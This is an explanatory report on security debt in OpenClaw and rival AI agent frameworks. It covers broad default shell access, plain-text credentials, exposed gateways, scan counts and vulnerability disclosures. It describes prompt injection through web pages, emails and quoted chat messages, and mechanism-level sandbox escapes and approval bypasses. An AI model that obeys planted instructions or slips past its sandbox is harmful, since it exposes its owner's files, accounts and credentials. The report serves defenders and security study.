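# Security debt in fast-adopted open-source AI agents with broad system permissions

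## What are hobbyist agent frameworks, and what is security debt?

An agent framework is software that lets a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep using tools until a user's task looks finished. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes answers, an agent can also read files, send mail from its owner's account and run commands on its owner's computer. Several of the most popular frameworks are free, open-source programs that began as hobby projects and run on hardware the owner controls. The best known is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began as a weekend project in November 2025. Within three months nearly 200,000 accounts had starred it on GitHub, the site where most open-source developers share their code.

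### From a chat message to a shell command

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows a request through an agent of this type, using the example of putting next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. If the owner types the request into Telegram, the message goes to the gateway, an always-running process that connects the agent to chat apps and to the model. The gateway checks whether the sender may talk to the agent, for instance against a list of approved accounts. The framework then assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the recent conversation, stored notes about the owner (here, the town they live in) and descriptions of the available tools and skills. It sends the prompt to the model, which may run on a company's servers or on the owner's machine.

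The model can only produce text, so it uses a tool by returning a structured request that names the tool and its inputs, such as a weather service and a town. The framework runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the longer list back to the model, which then picks the next step. That step might be a call to "exec", which runs shell commands, meaning typed instructions to the operating system. Exec was among the tools listed when Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, asked his OpenClaw agent what tools it had. A shell command can create the spreadsheet, but it can also delete or upload a folder. Unless the owner has put the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can access, the computer treats the command much as if the owner had typed it.

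The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the framework reaches a limit, and the gateway sends the reply back to Telegram. OpenClaw's official documentation page *Agent loop* describes the same sequence, with a default time limit of 48 hours per run. Timers and incoming web events can also start the loop, so nobody has to be present.

The most important detail of this design is that the framework puts the owner's request, its own safety rules and whatever the tools retrieve from the web into one list, which the model reads as a single text. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three alternatives and found that all four mix trusted and untrusted material in this way.

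The mixing makes prompt injection possible, in which an outsider places text in something the agent will read and the agent follows it as an instruction. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise a web page that contains hidden text telling the agent to disclose information from the conversation. The framework can include a written rule against obeying such text, but the rule is also just text in the model's input, so later text can override it.

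### Skills, plugins and registries

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, for doing a new task. A skill for filing receipts might tell the agent to search the inbox for invoices, read off the totals and enter them in a spreadsheet. Wang and colleagues divide a skill into three layers: metadata that help the agent decide when the skill applies, the instructions, and supporting material such as reference documents and scripts. Most of a skill is prose, which a computer cannot execute, so the model reads the instructions and decides which tools to call. The same skill can therefore lead to different commands depending on the model, the task and the rest of the conversation.

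A plugin is code that runs inside the framework. One OpenClaw plugin connects the agent to Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat service. Others can inspect or block a tool call before it runs, which gives them more control over the system than written instructions have.

A registry is a public service where people publish software for others to install. OpenClaw's registry is ClawHub. A user who wants the receipt skill can look for it there, write it by hand or, according to All Things Open, ask the agent to create it. Pirch and colleagues report that by May 2026, marketplaces offered more than a million skills for agents of this kind.

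### From weekend project to foundation

Willison traced the names of Steinberger's program through its revision history and found that it began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a command-line tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. On 3 December it became CLAWDIS, a "WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents", and by 19 December its description read "Personal AI Assistant". In under four weeks, it had gone from relaying messages to acting on someone's behalf. It was renamed Clawdbot in early January 2026. Anthropic, whose model is called Claude, complained about the trademark, and Steinberger changed the name to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw three days later.

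The project also took off that week. An entrepreneur had just opened Moltbook, a social network meant for agents, and curiosity about it drew attention to the software. The United Nations University (UNU) reported 60,000 new GitHub stars in 72 hours. In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a new foundation would take over the project. For a while volunteers did most of the work. Osawa and Drew, in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, described them as trying to keep up with a fast-changing product while keeping the experimental spirit that had started it.

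The foundation was in place by the summer. OpenClaw's announcement, *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation*, describes it as an American non-profit with ten initial full-time staff. Its independence has some limits, because OpenAI is a major donor and employs Steinberger, who still makes the technical decisions. OpenAI also pledges to keep the project open.

OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026, with a simpler installation, a rebuilt browser app and sessions that several people can share. OpenClaw's release post, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, credits 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project. Before that, the team had put out 106 releases in under eight months, or about one every two days. Releases have continued since, including OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026).

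The number of people who use OpenClaw is much harder to establish than the number who have starred it on GitHub. Willison recorded 114,000 stars at the end of January and 196,000 on 15 February. *OpenClaw vs Hermes Agent* (2026) reported 373,616 on 21 May, using GitHub's count. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), an interview with Steinberger and six other maintainers, reported about 388,000 stars on 26 August and 81,000 copies of the code made by other developers. Most of the growth in stars came in the first half of the year, and the count rose only about 4 percent between 21 May and 26 August. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, also noted that search interest had fallen well below its March peak.

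A GitHub star is a bookmark that a person can add with one click, without installing anything, and it stays in place after they lose interest. In early March 2026, only seven of the twenty most-starred projects on GitHub were software that a person could install and run; most of the others were tutorials and reading lists. Star counts also leave out people who install a program without ever visiting GitHub.

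The foundation gives a larger number, 4.5 million "new claws" a week, but doesn't explain how it was measured. If each were a new user, OpenClaw would gain over 230 million a year, so the figure presumably includes test installations, temporary copies and people running several agents. Download counts can also overstate the number of users. Amplifying's *npm downloads*, a tracker of coding agents, shows daily installs of OpenAI's Codex jumping from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million during one week in May 2026, then dropping back. Amplifying warns that a single automated build system can fetch a package thousands of times. OpenClaw has a very large number of users, but nobody outside the project can say how many.

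AutoGPT and Open Interpreter, both released in 2023, preceded OpenClaw. AutoGPT was among the first widely discussed programs to let a model pursue a goal with tools, and Open Interpreter let a model run code on the user's own computer. OpenClaw added chat apps, timers and skills written by strangers. Its success led developers to build alternatives. Hermes Agent ranked second in May, with about 160,000 stars. Nanobot's code is short enough to read, IronClaw prioritizes security over features, and Nvidia's NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw in a more restricted environment. NanoClaw runs everything in containers, a common form of sandbox, by default.

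### Security debt

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shipping imperfect code to borrowing money, an idea now called technical debt. A little debt gets the product out sooner, which is fine if the programmers soon rewrite the weak parts. Until they do, every later change takes longer than it should, and that extra work is the interest. Security people have adapted the phrase in more than one way. Veracode, a company that scans code for flaws, counts any flaw that stays open for more than a year as security debt. Fort's February 2026 post, *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, used the idea more loosely, saying that OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web, built up its "vulnerability debt" over 25 years and that OpenClaw reached a comparable exposure in weeks. The post offers no common measure for the two projects, and Fort's company builds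 its reputation by finding such flaws. The point about pace is still fair, and a one-year threshold would miss it because OpenClaw is only just over a year old.

For agent frameworks, it is useful to define security debt more broadly, as known or foreseeable weaknesses that a project accepts for the sake of speed and whose potential harm grows as more people use the software. This differs from the debt Cunningham described, in which programmers' shortcuts slowed their own later work. With security debt, developers gain the speed while users bear most of the risk, so developers have less reason to fix the weaknesses.

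Not everyone accepts that OpenClaw's broad access is a debt. In OpenClaw's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger argues that no program able to run tools, hold credentials and install plugins is safe by default, and mocks reports that find only that the agent runs commands. He is right that an assistant needs access to do tasks such as sorting an inbox, so not every permission should count as a weakness. A workable test is whether a safer design could do the same job. Pirch and colleagues conclude that some capabilities of these agents remain insecure by design, but that well-established operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the vulnerabilities. Only the avoidable part of the risk is debt, and it takes three forms.

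Permissive defaults are settings that give the agent more access than its task needs because a tighter setting would make the program more annoying to use. When OpenClaw's maintainers tightened the limits on which files the agent could work with, users complained. Every new user starts with the default, so as the program grows, the default affects more people and a stricter setting would break more people's routines. Version 2.0 also made OpenClaw easier to install for people who have never used a command line, and they are the least likely to look for a safer setting. Franzen judged that the release's capabilities increasingly addressed the old worries about isolation, "but not necessarily by default".

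Unrepaired flaws are mistakes in the code that allow something the maintainers never intended. Fort's team found one in OpenClaw's voice-call extension, where an anonymous caller with an empty caller ID could bypass the list of permitted numbers and reach the agent and its tools. The maintainers fixed it, but a flaw like that exists in every copy running the affected feature, and a fix protects only the owners who install it. Popularity also gives attackers and researchers more reason to look for the next flaw. Meanwhile, the code keeps changing, with the project going from 10,000 recorded changes in mid-February to more than 80,000 in late August. Version 2.0 alone contained roughly half of all the contributions the maintainers had ever merged.

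The third form is trust in unvetted add-ons, which can hurt a user even if their copy of OpenClaw has sensible settings and no known flaws. When a user installs a stranger's skill, the agent follows its instructions. A bigger audience attracts more publishers, including dishonest ones, and gives each bad skill more potential victims. Reviewers cannot keep up by reading every skill carefully. At one minute per skill, one person working full time would need about eight years to read a million.

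Package registries and browser extensions have already raised similar security problems. npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python code, let almost anyone publish a package, and a package can run commands on a developer's machine with the developer's own permissions. A browser extension can read and alter the pages its user visits, including a mailbox or bank account where the user is already logged in. In both cases, strangers' code runs with the user's authority, as a skill's scripts do. The people running these systems changed the rules after problems began, so there is a record of what helped. The comparison is weakest for skills that contain no code. A scanner can search a package for suspicious commands, but a harmful skill may consist of a few sentences in English that the model turns into commands only later, on the user's machine.

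## What can an agent reach under its default settings?

A newly installed OpenClaw agent can do almost anything its owner can do on a computer, without asking first. Most of the default protections make it hard for strangers to message the agent or connect to its gateway. Few limit what the agent does once someone has reached it. Several settings changed during 2026, so an agent installed in January had different protections from one installed in October.

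### Shell commands, the sandbox and plugins

Two OpenClaw settings control shell commands. The first, "security", determines which commands can run: none ("deny"), only those on an approved list ("allowlist") or all of them ("full"). The second, "ask", determines when the owner has to confirm a command: never ("off"), when it isn't on the list ("on-miss") or every time ("always"). On 25 November 2026, OpenClaw's documentation page *Exec approvals* listed the defaults for commands on the owner's computer as "full" and "off". With these defaults, if the model classifies a folder as clutter, it can delete the folder without the owner's confirmation.

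The maintainers call this combination "YOLO mode". It may not have been the original default. In mid-April 2026, OpenClaw described it on one page as "now the default host behavior". That wording was not on the page in late February, so the default probably changed in between.

A related setting determines what happens when a command needs approval and nobody is there to give it. In May, OpenClaw listed the default as running the command, and by July it had changed the default to refusing it. The change only helps owners who have turned approvals on, which takes one command. That command selects a preset called "cautious", which runs listed commands and asks about the rest.

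An owner who adds Python to the approved list lets the agent run any code, including code that the model writes into the command itself. OpenClaw has an extra check for such commands, but it is off by default.

The sandbox is also off by default. OpenClaw's *Security*, the fullest official account of the defaults, described it as opt-in in July 2026, and TechSpot reported that version 2.0 left it off. A release on 31 March had changed where commands run when the owner hasn't chosen a location. According to the release notes, the new "auto" setting uses a sandbox if one is available and otherwise runs the command directly on the computer. An explicit request for a sandbox fails if none is available, so a command the owner meant to isolate doesn't run outside one unnoticed.

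If the owner turns on the sandbox, OpenClaw runs the agent's tools in a container, by default one made with Docker, where they can't access the agent's normal working folder. OpenClaw also blocks the container from being connected to folders that commonly hold passwords and keys.

The tool sandbox doesn't confine plugins, which run inside the gateway process. The maintainers tell users to treat plugins as trusted code. A malicious plugin could do anything the gateway can, which presumably includes reading credentials held in the gateway's memory.

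From 31 March 2026, OpenClaw blocked a plugin's installation if its built-in scan found dangerous code or failed to finish, unless the owner overrode the block. By July the maintainers had removed this local blocking, and the override no longer did anything. Owners can supply their own program to accept or refuse installations, but an owner who doesn't know about this option gets no check on their own machine.

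### Who can talk to the agent

OpenClaw is much stricter about who may give the agent orders. When an unknown person sends it a direct message, OpenClaw replies with a pairing code and ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. The code expires after an hour, and each channel can have at most three pending requests. Pairing was already the default in January 2026. In October OpenClaw listed a few exceptions, such as the workplace chat service ClickClack, where the agent trusts every member of the workspace. In group chats, the agent answers only in approved groups, and usually only when someone mentions it.

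Everyone who can message an agent can direct the same tools, so approving a friend to ask about dinner plans also lets that friend ask for a file. The maintainers advise people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways, preferably on separate machines or at least under separate user accounts.

By July 2026, the gateway refused connections without valid authentication, and setup generated a token, a long password for programs, even for connections from the same computer. OpenClaw still described this as the default in September. Earlier, according to the project's documentation of 12 January, the gateway checked for a token only if the owner had configured one, although the setup wizard had begun to generate one. Anyone who skipped the wizard could leave the gateway open to every program on the machine.

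The token also gives full control to any caller who uses it with the gateway's web API, even if the request asks for narrower permissions.

### Did the gateway listen to the whole network?

A missing or stolen token matters most if outsiders can reach the gateway, and sources disagree about whether they could by default. The security company SecurityScorecard, which found tens of thousands of exposed instances in early 2026, said that OpenClaw listened by default on 0.0.0.0, meaning every network connection the computer has. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reported the finding and the company's view that the default should be 127.0.0.1, which only programs on the same computer can reach. The project says 127.0.0.1 was already the default.

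The evidence suggests that, in ordinary installations, the gateway listens only on the local address by default. The project's January 2026 documentation gave this default, as does an advisory for versions up to 2026.2.9 in a database kept by GitLab, a code-hosting company. The advisory may repeat the maintainers' description, so it isn't a strong independent check. Mohammed (2026), in *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac*, provides a better check, having installed version 2026.9.3 and found the gateway listening only on 127.0.0.1. That doesn't establish how an installation behaved in January, but none of the project's documentation from January to October gives 0.0.0.0 as the ordinary default.

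SecurityScorecard's description does fit container images, the ready-made packages that people use to run OpenClaw inside Docker. The maintainers acknowledged in October that these listen beyond the local machine by default. They do so because a program that listens only inside its own container can't receive connections from outside it, even from the computer running the container. Docker can also send incoming traffic around the computer's ordinary firewall rules, so an owner might believe the firewall had closed a port that was still open.

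Other owners will have opened the gateway on purpose to reach their agent from elsewhere. SecurityScorecard found 45 percent of the exposed instances on Alibaba Cloud, where owners always connect to the machine remotely. Most likely, the scan found a mixture of containers and gateways that owners had opened, and the company mistook their exposure for the default everywhere. *Network Security*, an unsigned third-party guide, suggests another possible source of confusion. It lists 0.0.0.0 as an "extreme fallback" for the local setting, but adds that OpenClaw refuses to start if that setting produces a non-local address.

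The dispute matters less for a typical laptop than for a rented server, which has no home router in front of it. A home router normally blocks connections that start on the internet, so even a gateway listening on 0.0.0.0 would usually be reachable only from other devices on the same network.

### Where the credentials are

An agent needs its owner's credentials to act for them, and OpenClaw keeps most of these in one folder, .openclaw, in the owner's home directory. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* described the layout in September 2026. The main configuration file can contain the gateway's token and the tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack. A subfolder holds the WhatsApp login, and databases hold the logins for AI models and the access tokens for some outside services. As recently as May, OpenClaw stored the model logins in a plain text file.

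Moving a login into a database doesn't by itself encrypt it. The maintainers advise owners to encrypt the whole disk, which protects the data on a stolen laptop but doesn't hide it from a program running while the owner is logged in. They also recommend file permissions that block other users of the computer, but these don't block the agent, because its shell normally runs under the owner's account.

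Many credentials are stored on disk as plain text. Kunpeng's guide for users of its server hardware, *Manage API Keys Throughout the Lifecycle, Prohibit Plaintext Storage, and Rotate Keys*, describes this as OpenClaw's default for API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach paid services. Since late February, owners have been able to use a secret reference instead. They keep the key elsewhere, such as in a password manager, and the configuration file records only where to find it. The gateway fetches the key when it starts and keeps it in memory.

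Secret references are optional, and OpenClaw acknowledged in May that they reduce the danger only after the owner has moved every supported credential and removed the old copies. Until then, the agent can open the leftover files with its ordinary file or shell tools. Old copies are easy to miss. The identity company Auth0 reported that keys owners thought they had deleted survived in backup files.

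Secrets can also turn up in conversation records, which can include passwords that the owner pasted into a chat, the contents of files and the output of commands. OpenClaw tries to remove recognisable secrets from logs and transcripts, and by September owners could no longer switch this off. But it works by matching patterns, so an unusual password in the middle of a sentence may well get through.

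### What one agent can reach on a laptop

Suppose someone installs OpenClaw on their everyday laptop, connects their mailbox and leaves the shell settings alone. They also let the agent use their normal browser profile instead of the default, a separate profile without their logins. This is an easy choice to make, because an agent can't check an order or fill in a work form on a site where it isn't logged in.

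| Access | What the agent can reach | What limits it by default |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Files the owner can open, including documents, photos, keys for logging in to other computers, cloud passwords and OpenClaw's own folder; programs the owner can start; devices on the home network | No approval prompt and no sandbox, though the operating system usually still demands a password for system-wide changes |
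| Mailbox | Old messages and attachments, new mail as it arrives, and the ability to write to anyone as the owner | Whatever limits the mail provider or the owner placed on the connection |
| Everyday browser profile | Sites where the owner is already logged in, such as a shop, a bank or an employer's systems | The browser tool blocks addresses on the private network; some sites ask for a second confirmation |

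An agent with several of these kinds of access can reach more than the individual rows show. Many websites let users reset a forgotten password by email, so an agent with the mailbox and the browser could get into accounts that the owner never connected to it. The block on private addresses applies to the browser tool, so a shell command could still contact the home router. Techzine also lists password manager databases among the things an intruder could take from an exposed agent. A locked database is encrypted, but the agent could copy it for someone else to attack later.

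The agent can also create scheduled jobs that continue after a task has finished. If the owner has paired a second Mac, the agent can run commands there too, again without asking by default. With messaging tools it can write across different chats and services, so an instruction that arrives on Telegram could lead to a message on WhatsApp. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) noted that it can also take screenshots.

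The agent would be using permissions that the owner gave it or that came with the installation, so none of this requires a flaw in the code.

### Is full access a flaw or a choice?

OpenClaw's maintainers designed the program as a personal assistant, with each gateway serving one trusted person or one group whose members trust each other. Someone who can already type commands on a computer gains no new power by asking an agent to type them. In that setting, the maintainers describe running commands without prompts as "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself".

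The argument for this is sensible, since people want an agent that can sort files overnight or answer a message while they are on a train, and a program that stops for approval before every command can't do that. The maintainers' stated order of defence is to decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to assume that someone may manipulate the model anyway. In late February 2026, OpenClaw added a check that warns owners when several people seem to be sharing an agent, because sharing breaks the assumption that each agent has one trusted user.

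Critics reply that trusting the owner isn't enough, because other people's words also reach the model. A stranger who can't get past pairing can still email the owner, and an agent that reads the owner's email will read that message too. Krebs on Security (2026) described assistants of this kind as blurring the line between data and code, which is the weakness behind prompt injection.

The maintainers concede in their documentation that prompt injection doesn't require public access to the agent, since web pages, emails, attachments and pasted text can all carry hostile instructions. A stranger's chat message can also get around the list of approved senders, because when an approved person replies to it, the quoted text reaches the model by default.

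In February, OpenClaw began labeling content from web tools as external, and later versions also remove certain character sequences that could make outside text look like a system message to some models. But the maintainers call written guardrails "soft guidance". For hard enforcement, they recommend limits on tools, approval of commands, sandboxing and lists of approved senders. On an ordinary installation, approvals and the sandbox are off, and the list of senders doesn't control what a web page or an email contains. Only limits on tools remain, and the agent can use the shell unless someone has removed its access.

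The same gap affects how the project handles reports of flaws. The maintainers usually close a report that shows only prompt injection, unless the attacker also bypasses a policy, a login or a sandbox. The rule is consistent, since without it every successful trick on a model would count as a new flaw in OpenClaw. But a report of an email that gets a default agent to upload a private file may not qualify, because there was no approval prompt or sandbox to bypass.

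The critics have the stronger case on this point. The single-owner assumption is a good reason to let the owner run any command, but a much weaker reason to let a stranger's text lead to any command, and the software can't reliably distinguish the two. In May, the maintainers advised starting with the smallest access that works and widening it later, but the defaults start with broad access. The maintainers' ready-made secure configuration blocks shell commands entirely and keeps the agent's file tools inside its working folder.

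By October, the official security page opened with the statement that OpenClaw "ships with conservative defaults". According to the page, users who keep those defaults are in good shape. "Conservative" is a fair description of the page's examples, which were about network access and who can message the agent, but the list of exceptions didn't mention the shell.

Shea-Blymyer, a researcher interviewed by Fortune (2026), thought that most average users were unlikely to fully understand the security problems, even though OpenClaw's documentation tries to warn them. He also saw a basic tension in these systems, because more access makes an agent both more interesting and more dangerous. If he is right about users, thorough documentation won't make up for permissive default settings.

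### What version 2.0 changed

Version 2.0 gave owners finer controls. OpenClaw's release notes, *v2026.8.1*, describe four permission levels that owners can set for each session: read-only, guarded, workspace and full. Only administrators can choose full access, but the owner of a personal installation is normally its administrator. A single request can't loosen a stricter setting on its session.

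Approvals also became more specific. A reusable approval can cover a single command with specific inputs in one folder, and OpenClaw checks that a script hasn't changed since the owner reviewed it. Cancelling a task now cancels its pending approvals, so a leftover approval can't restart it.

Another addition, the Secret Store, lets owners mark a stored credential, such as a password, as protected. When the agent needs the credential, the gateway inserts the real value into an approved web request without showing it to the model. This works only for certain encrypted web requests sent from the gateway's computer. If owners instead mark a value as readable by the agent, a command can print it or send it elsewhere.

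The Secret Store doesn't encrypt its contents on disk and relies on the permissions of OpenClaw's folder to protect them. If the agent has an unrestricted shell under the same account, those permissions may not stop it from reading the file. The protected route is still useful because it keeps passwords out of ordinary conversations and records.

Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that setup now stops a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without authentication. But setup also begins by searching the computer for the owner's existing AI accounts, including ChatGPT and Claude logins, and tests the chosen one before saving it. OpenClaw moved much of the remaining configuration out of the first run so people could start chatting sooner.

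By default, OpenClaw can now automatically approve a new device on a private network after checking its identity through SSH, a standard system for logging in to remote computers. Owners who want to approve every device themselves have to turn this setting off.

The main shell default did not change. Existing sessions without a permission level kept their earlier settings after the upgrade, and new sessions were not automatically more restricted. When Mohammed tested version 2026.9.3 in September, the interface showed "Default (Full Access)". The November documentation still listed "full" as the default for commands on the owner's computer.

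### How other frameworks start

NanoClaw runs the whole agent in a container by default, whereas OpenClaw's optional sandbox isolates the tools and leaves the gateway outside. Cohen's *NanoClaw V2* also describes approval requests sent through messaging apps, which the owner can answer from a phone. Netclaw's *Secrets Management* says the framework encrypts stored credentials and blocks the agent from reading certain secret files.

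Like OpenClaw, Anthropic's commercial coding agent Claude Code runs commands on users' computers. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announced that "auto" had become Claude Code's default permission mode. OpenClaw offers a setting with the same name, which runs commands on an approved list and sends other eligible commands to an automatic reviewer. The reviewer can allow a command once, refuse it or ask a person.

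| Framework | Default or standard design | OpenClaw's default |
|---|---|---|
| NanoClaw V2 | Sandbox around the whole agent, with approvals through messaging apps | No sandbox, and no approval prompts for ordinary shell commands |
| Netclaw | Encrypted credentials, with some secret files off limits to the agent | Plain-text credentials accepted, and readable by the agent if they are in files it can open |
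| Claude Code | "Auto" permission mode since August 2026 | "Full" mode, with "auto" available as an option |

These descriptions come from the developers, and the defaults may work less well in practice. Netclaw keeps its encryption keys on the same computer as the encrypted credentials, so the credentials' safety depends largely on whether its block on secret files also stops shell commands. A sandbox does little to protect a mailbox that the owner has connected to the agent inside it.

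Even so, the comparison suggests that much of OpenClaw's default access is avoidable. An agent can answer email without being able to read every key stored on the laptop. OpenClaw already includes settings that would narrow this access, but the maintainers have chosen to leave finding them to the owner.

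## How has that access led to real harm?

An agent with its owner's access can do damage in four main ways. An attacker can reach its gateway over the internet, exploit a flaw in its code, or plant instructions in something it reads. The agent can also make a harmful mistake on its own. Each of these has been documented, but many of the cases come from researchers testing their own agents or decoys. The largest published numbers are counts of computers that might be open to attack, so they are of little use for estimating how many people were harmed.

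### When every visitor looks like the owner

In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln found that strangers could use some OpenClaw control panels, the web pages where owners manage their agents. The gateway trusted any connection from its own computer, on the assumption that only the owner could make one. But people often put online services behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives visitors' requests and passes them along. If the proxy ran on the same computer as the gateway, every visitor's connection appeared to come from that computer, so the gateway trusted it.

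HackingPassion, a security blog, reported that O'Reilly found more than 1,800 control panels within seconds using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Eight were completely open, so any visitor could run commands and read the configuration. Another 47 had working authentication. The blog describes the rest only as somewhere in between, so there is firm evidence of only eight agents that anyone could take over.

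According to the security company Bitdefender, outsiders could in several cases collect API keys and read entire private conversations through exposed panels. They could also have written to other people in the owner's name.

The maintainers fixed the problem within days in *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*, where they thanked an account that appears to be O'Reilly's. The gateway no longer treats a request as local if it was forwarded by a proxy the owner hasn't listed as trusted, and it rejects such requests if authentication is off.

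Attackers were already looking for these gateways. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) describes a decoy gateway that received its first probes within minutes. Within hours, some visitors were using attacks written for the gateway's own protocol. Because the target was a decoy, this is good evidence of attempts but not of successful break-ins elsewhere.

### What the internet scans found

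*OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, gives one of the first large counts of exposed OpenClaw instances. The number rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week, as of 31 January. Most of these instances still required a token before a visitor could see or do anything.

SecurityScorecard published a larger count on 9 February. It first searched for the titles of control panels and found 24,034 instances. It then searched for the icon that browsers show beside a page's title, which raised the total to 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses. Techzine reported that 23,505 of the 40,214 instances, about six in ten, showed an active control panel.

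Many instances were badly out of date. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a review broadly sympathetic to OpenClaw, reports that 39.5 percent of the panels still showed the name Clawdbot, 38.5 percent showed Moltbot and 22 percent showed OpenClaw. The project took its current name on 30 January, a day after the release that fixed three serious flaws, so the 78 percent or so of instances with older names probably lacked the fixes. A name is only a rough guide to the version, and some of the panels with the new name may have been outdated too.

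SecurityScorecard judged 12,812 of the 40,214 instances (32 percent) open to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run programs on the computer from elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* also reported that 63 percent of the deployments were "vulnerable". That figure must use a broader definition or a different base, because 12,812 is not 63 percent of either the instances or the addresses.

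SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* later gave a share of 35.4 percent. This figure is easier to trace because HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* reported 15,200 vulnerable instances and 42,900 addresses, and dividing the first number by the second gives 35.4 percent.

Even the lower shares don't show that an attacker could break into a third of the gateways without any action by the owner. An outdated version makes an attack possible, but one of the flaws that SecurityScorecard highlighted works only if the owner opens a malicious link.

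Jeremy Turner, who leads the company's threat research, said the number of exposed machines is usually highest in the first scan for a flaw, then falls as owners install the fix. With OpenClaw, the number kept growing because new people were installing it faster than existing users were closing their gateways.

### Why do the totals differ so much?

Later counts were much higher, but they did not rise steadily. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, a press report, gave SecurityScorecard's updated total. longform.social, a personal site, cited a March count by Censys. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeated a far larger number from other sources. The data-security company Cyera checked two search engines in May for *Claw Chain* (2026).

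| Date in 2026 | Source | Exposed instances | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Search for two older panel titles |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard, in Techzine | 40,214 | Search for panel icons |
| February | SecurityScorecard, in *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* | Over 135,000 | Updated total from the same company |
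| 31 March | Censys, in longform.social | 63,070 | Web headers, certificates and other signs of the program |
| Late March | *ASTELD* | About 500,000 | Reported "live checks" |
| May | Cyera | About 65,000 | Shodan |
| May | Cyera | About 180,000 | ZoomEye, a similar search engine |

Growth explains why the counts rose during January and February, but not why two search engines differed almost threefold in the same month. The counts also depend heavily on how a scanner recognises OpenClaw. In January, Censys searched for "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed panels that already had the new name. SecurityScorecard found some 16,000 more instances after switching from titles to icons, although the total was also growing at the time.

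Scanners also differ in what they count. One address can host several instances, and a count covering two weeks includes machines online for only an afternoon. For example, Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reported more than 30,000 instances seen between 27 January and 8 February.

Modat (2026), another scanning company, found 1,487 computers announcing the software through mDNS, a system that devices use to advertise their services. It then tested whether outsiders could open the control panels on the advertised ports, and only 88 were accessible.

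The 500,000 figure is the least reliable of these. It is nearly eight times what Censys found at about the same time, and *ASTELD* repeats it without running a new scan. An estimate of tens of thousands of exposed instances in spring 2026 is well supported, but the true number may have been in the low hundreds of thousands.

Scans count an instance as exposed when a computer on the public internet responds like an OpenClaw gateway. That computer might have a strong password, be a forgotten test with no mailbox attached, or be a decoy like the one Fogel and Cohen built. The scans also miss many people at risk, because some attacks work against a gateway that listens only on the owner's own computer, the default for ordinary installations.

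### A flaw that needed one click

The best-known attack of that kind exploits CVE-2026-25253, a publicly catalogued flaw rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) explains that the software accepted a gateway address contained in a link and connected to it without asking, which gave away the owner's access token. An attacker who had made the link could then use the token to control the agent and run code on the owner's computer.

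Neither keeping the gateway off the internet nor using a home router prevented this, because the owner's own browser made the connection.

According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, researchers at the security company DepthFirst identified the flaw, which became public on 3 February, a few days after the maintainers had fixed it. Tests showed that a malicious page could take the token within milliseconds of a visit. The university reported no confirmed widespread exploitation, though isolated cases remain possible. It also advised people who had visited untrusted sites with an old version to replace their tokens and credentials. Updating the software doesn't stop someone from using an API key they have already copied.

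### Four flaws behind the first line of defence

Cyera reported four more flaws on 22 April 2026, two of them in OpenShell, a sandbox that OpenClaw can use. The maintainers published fixes the next day. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains how each flaw worked.

CVE-2026-44112, rated 9.6, allowed an attacker to write files outside the sandbox. OpenShell first checked that a file was in a permitted folder, then wrote to it. In the short gap between those steps, an attacker could redirect the write to another part of the computer. This let them change settings there and keep access to the machine after the task ended.

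CVE-2026-44113, rated 7.7, was the same timing error in the code that read files. It could reveal passwords and configuration files that the sandbox was supposed to block access to.

CVE-2026-44118, rated 7.8, let a program started by the agent gain the owner's powers in OpenClaw. If the program had a valid token for the local connection, it could claim to be acting for the owner, and OpenClaw did not check that claim against the program's login. The program could then change security settings or create scheduled jobs.

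CVE-2026-44115, rated 8.8, affected people who restricted their agent to approved commands. OpenClaw checked the text of a command before running it, but the shell could then replace part of that text with a stored value. A command that looked harmless could therefore print an API key.

All four flaws required an attacker to already have some influence over the agent, for instance through prompt injection or a malicious plugin. Three mattered mainly to owners who had added protection, either OpenShell or a list of approved commands. A default installation has no sandbox for an attacker to escape from.

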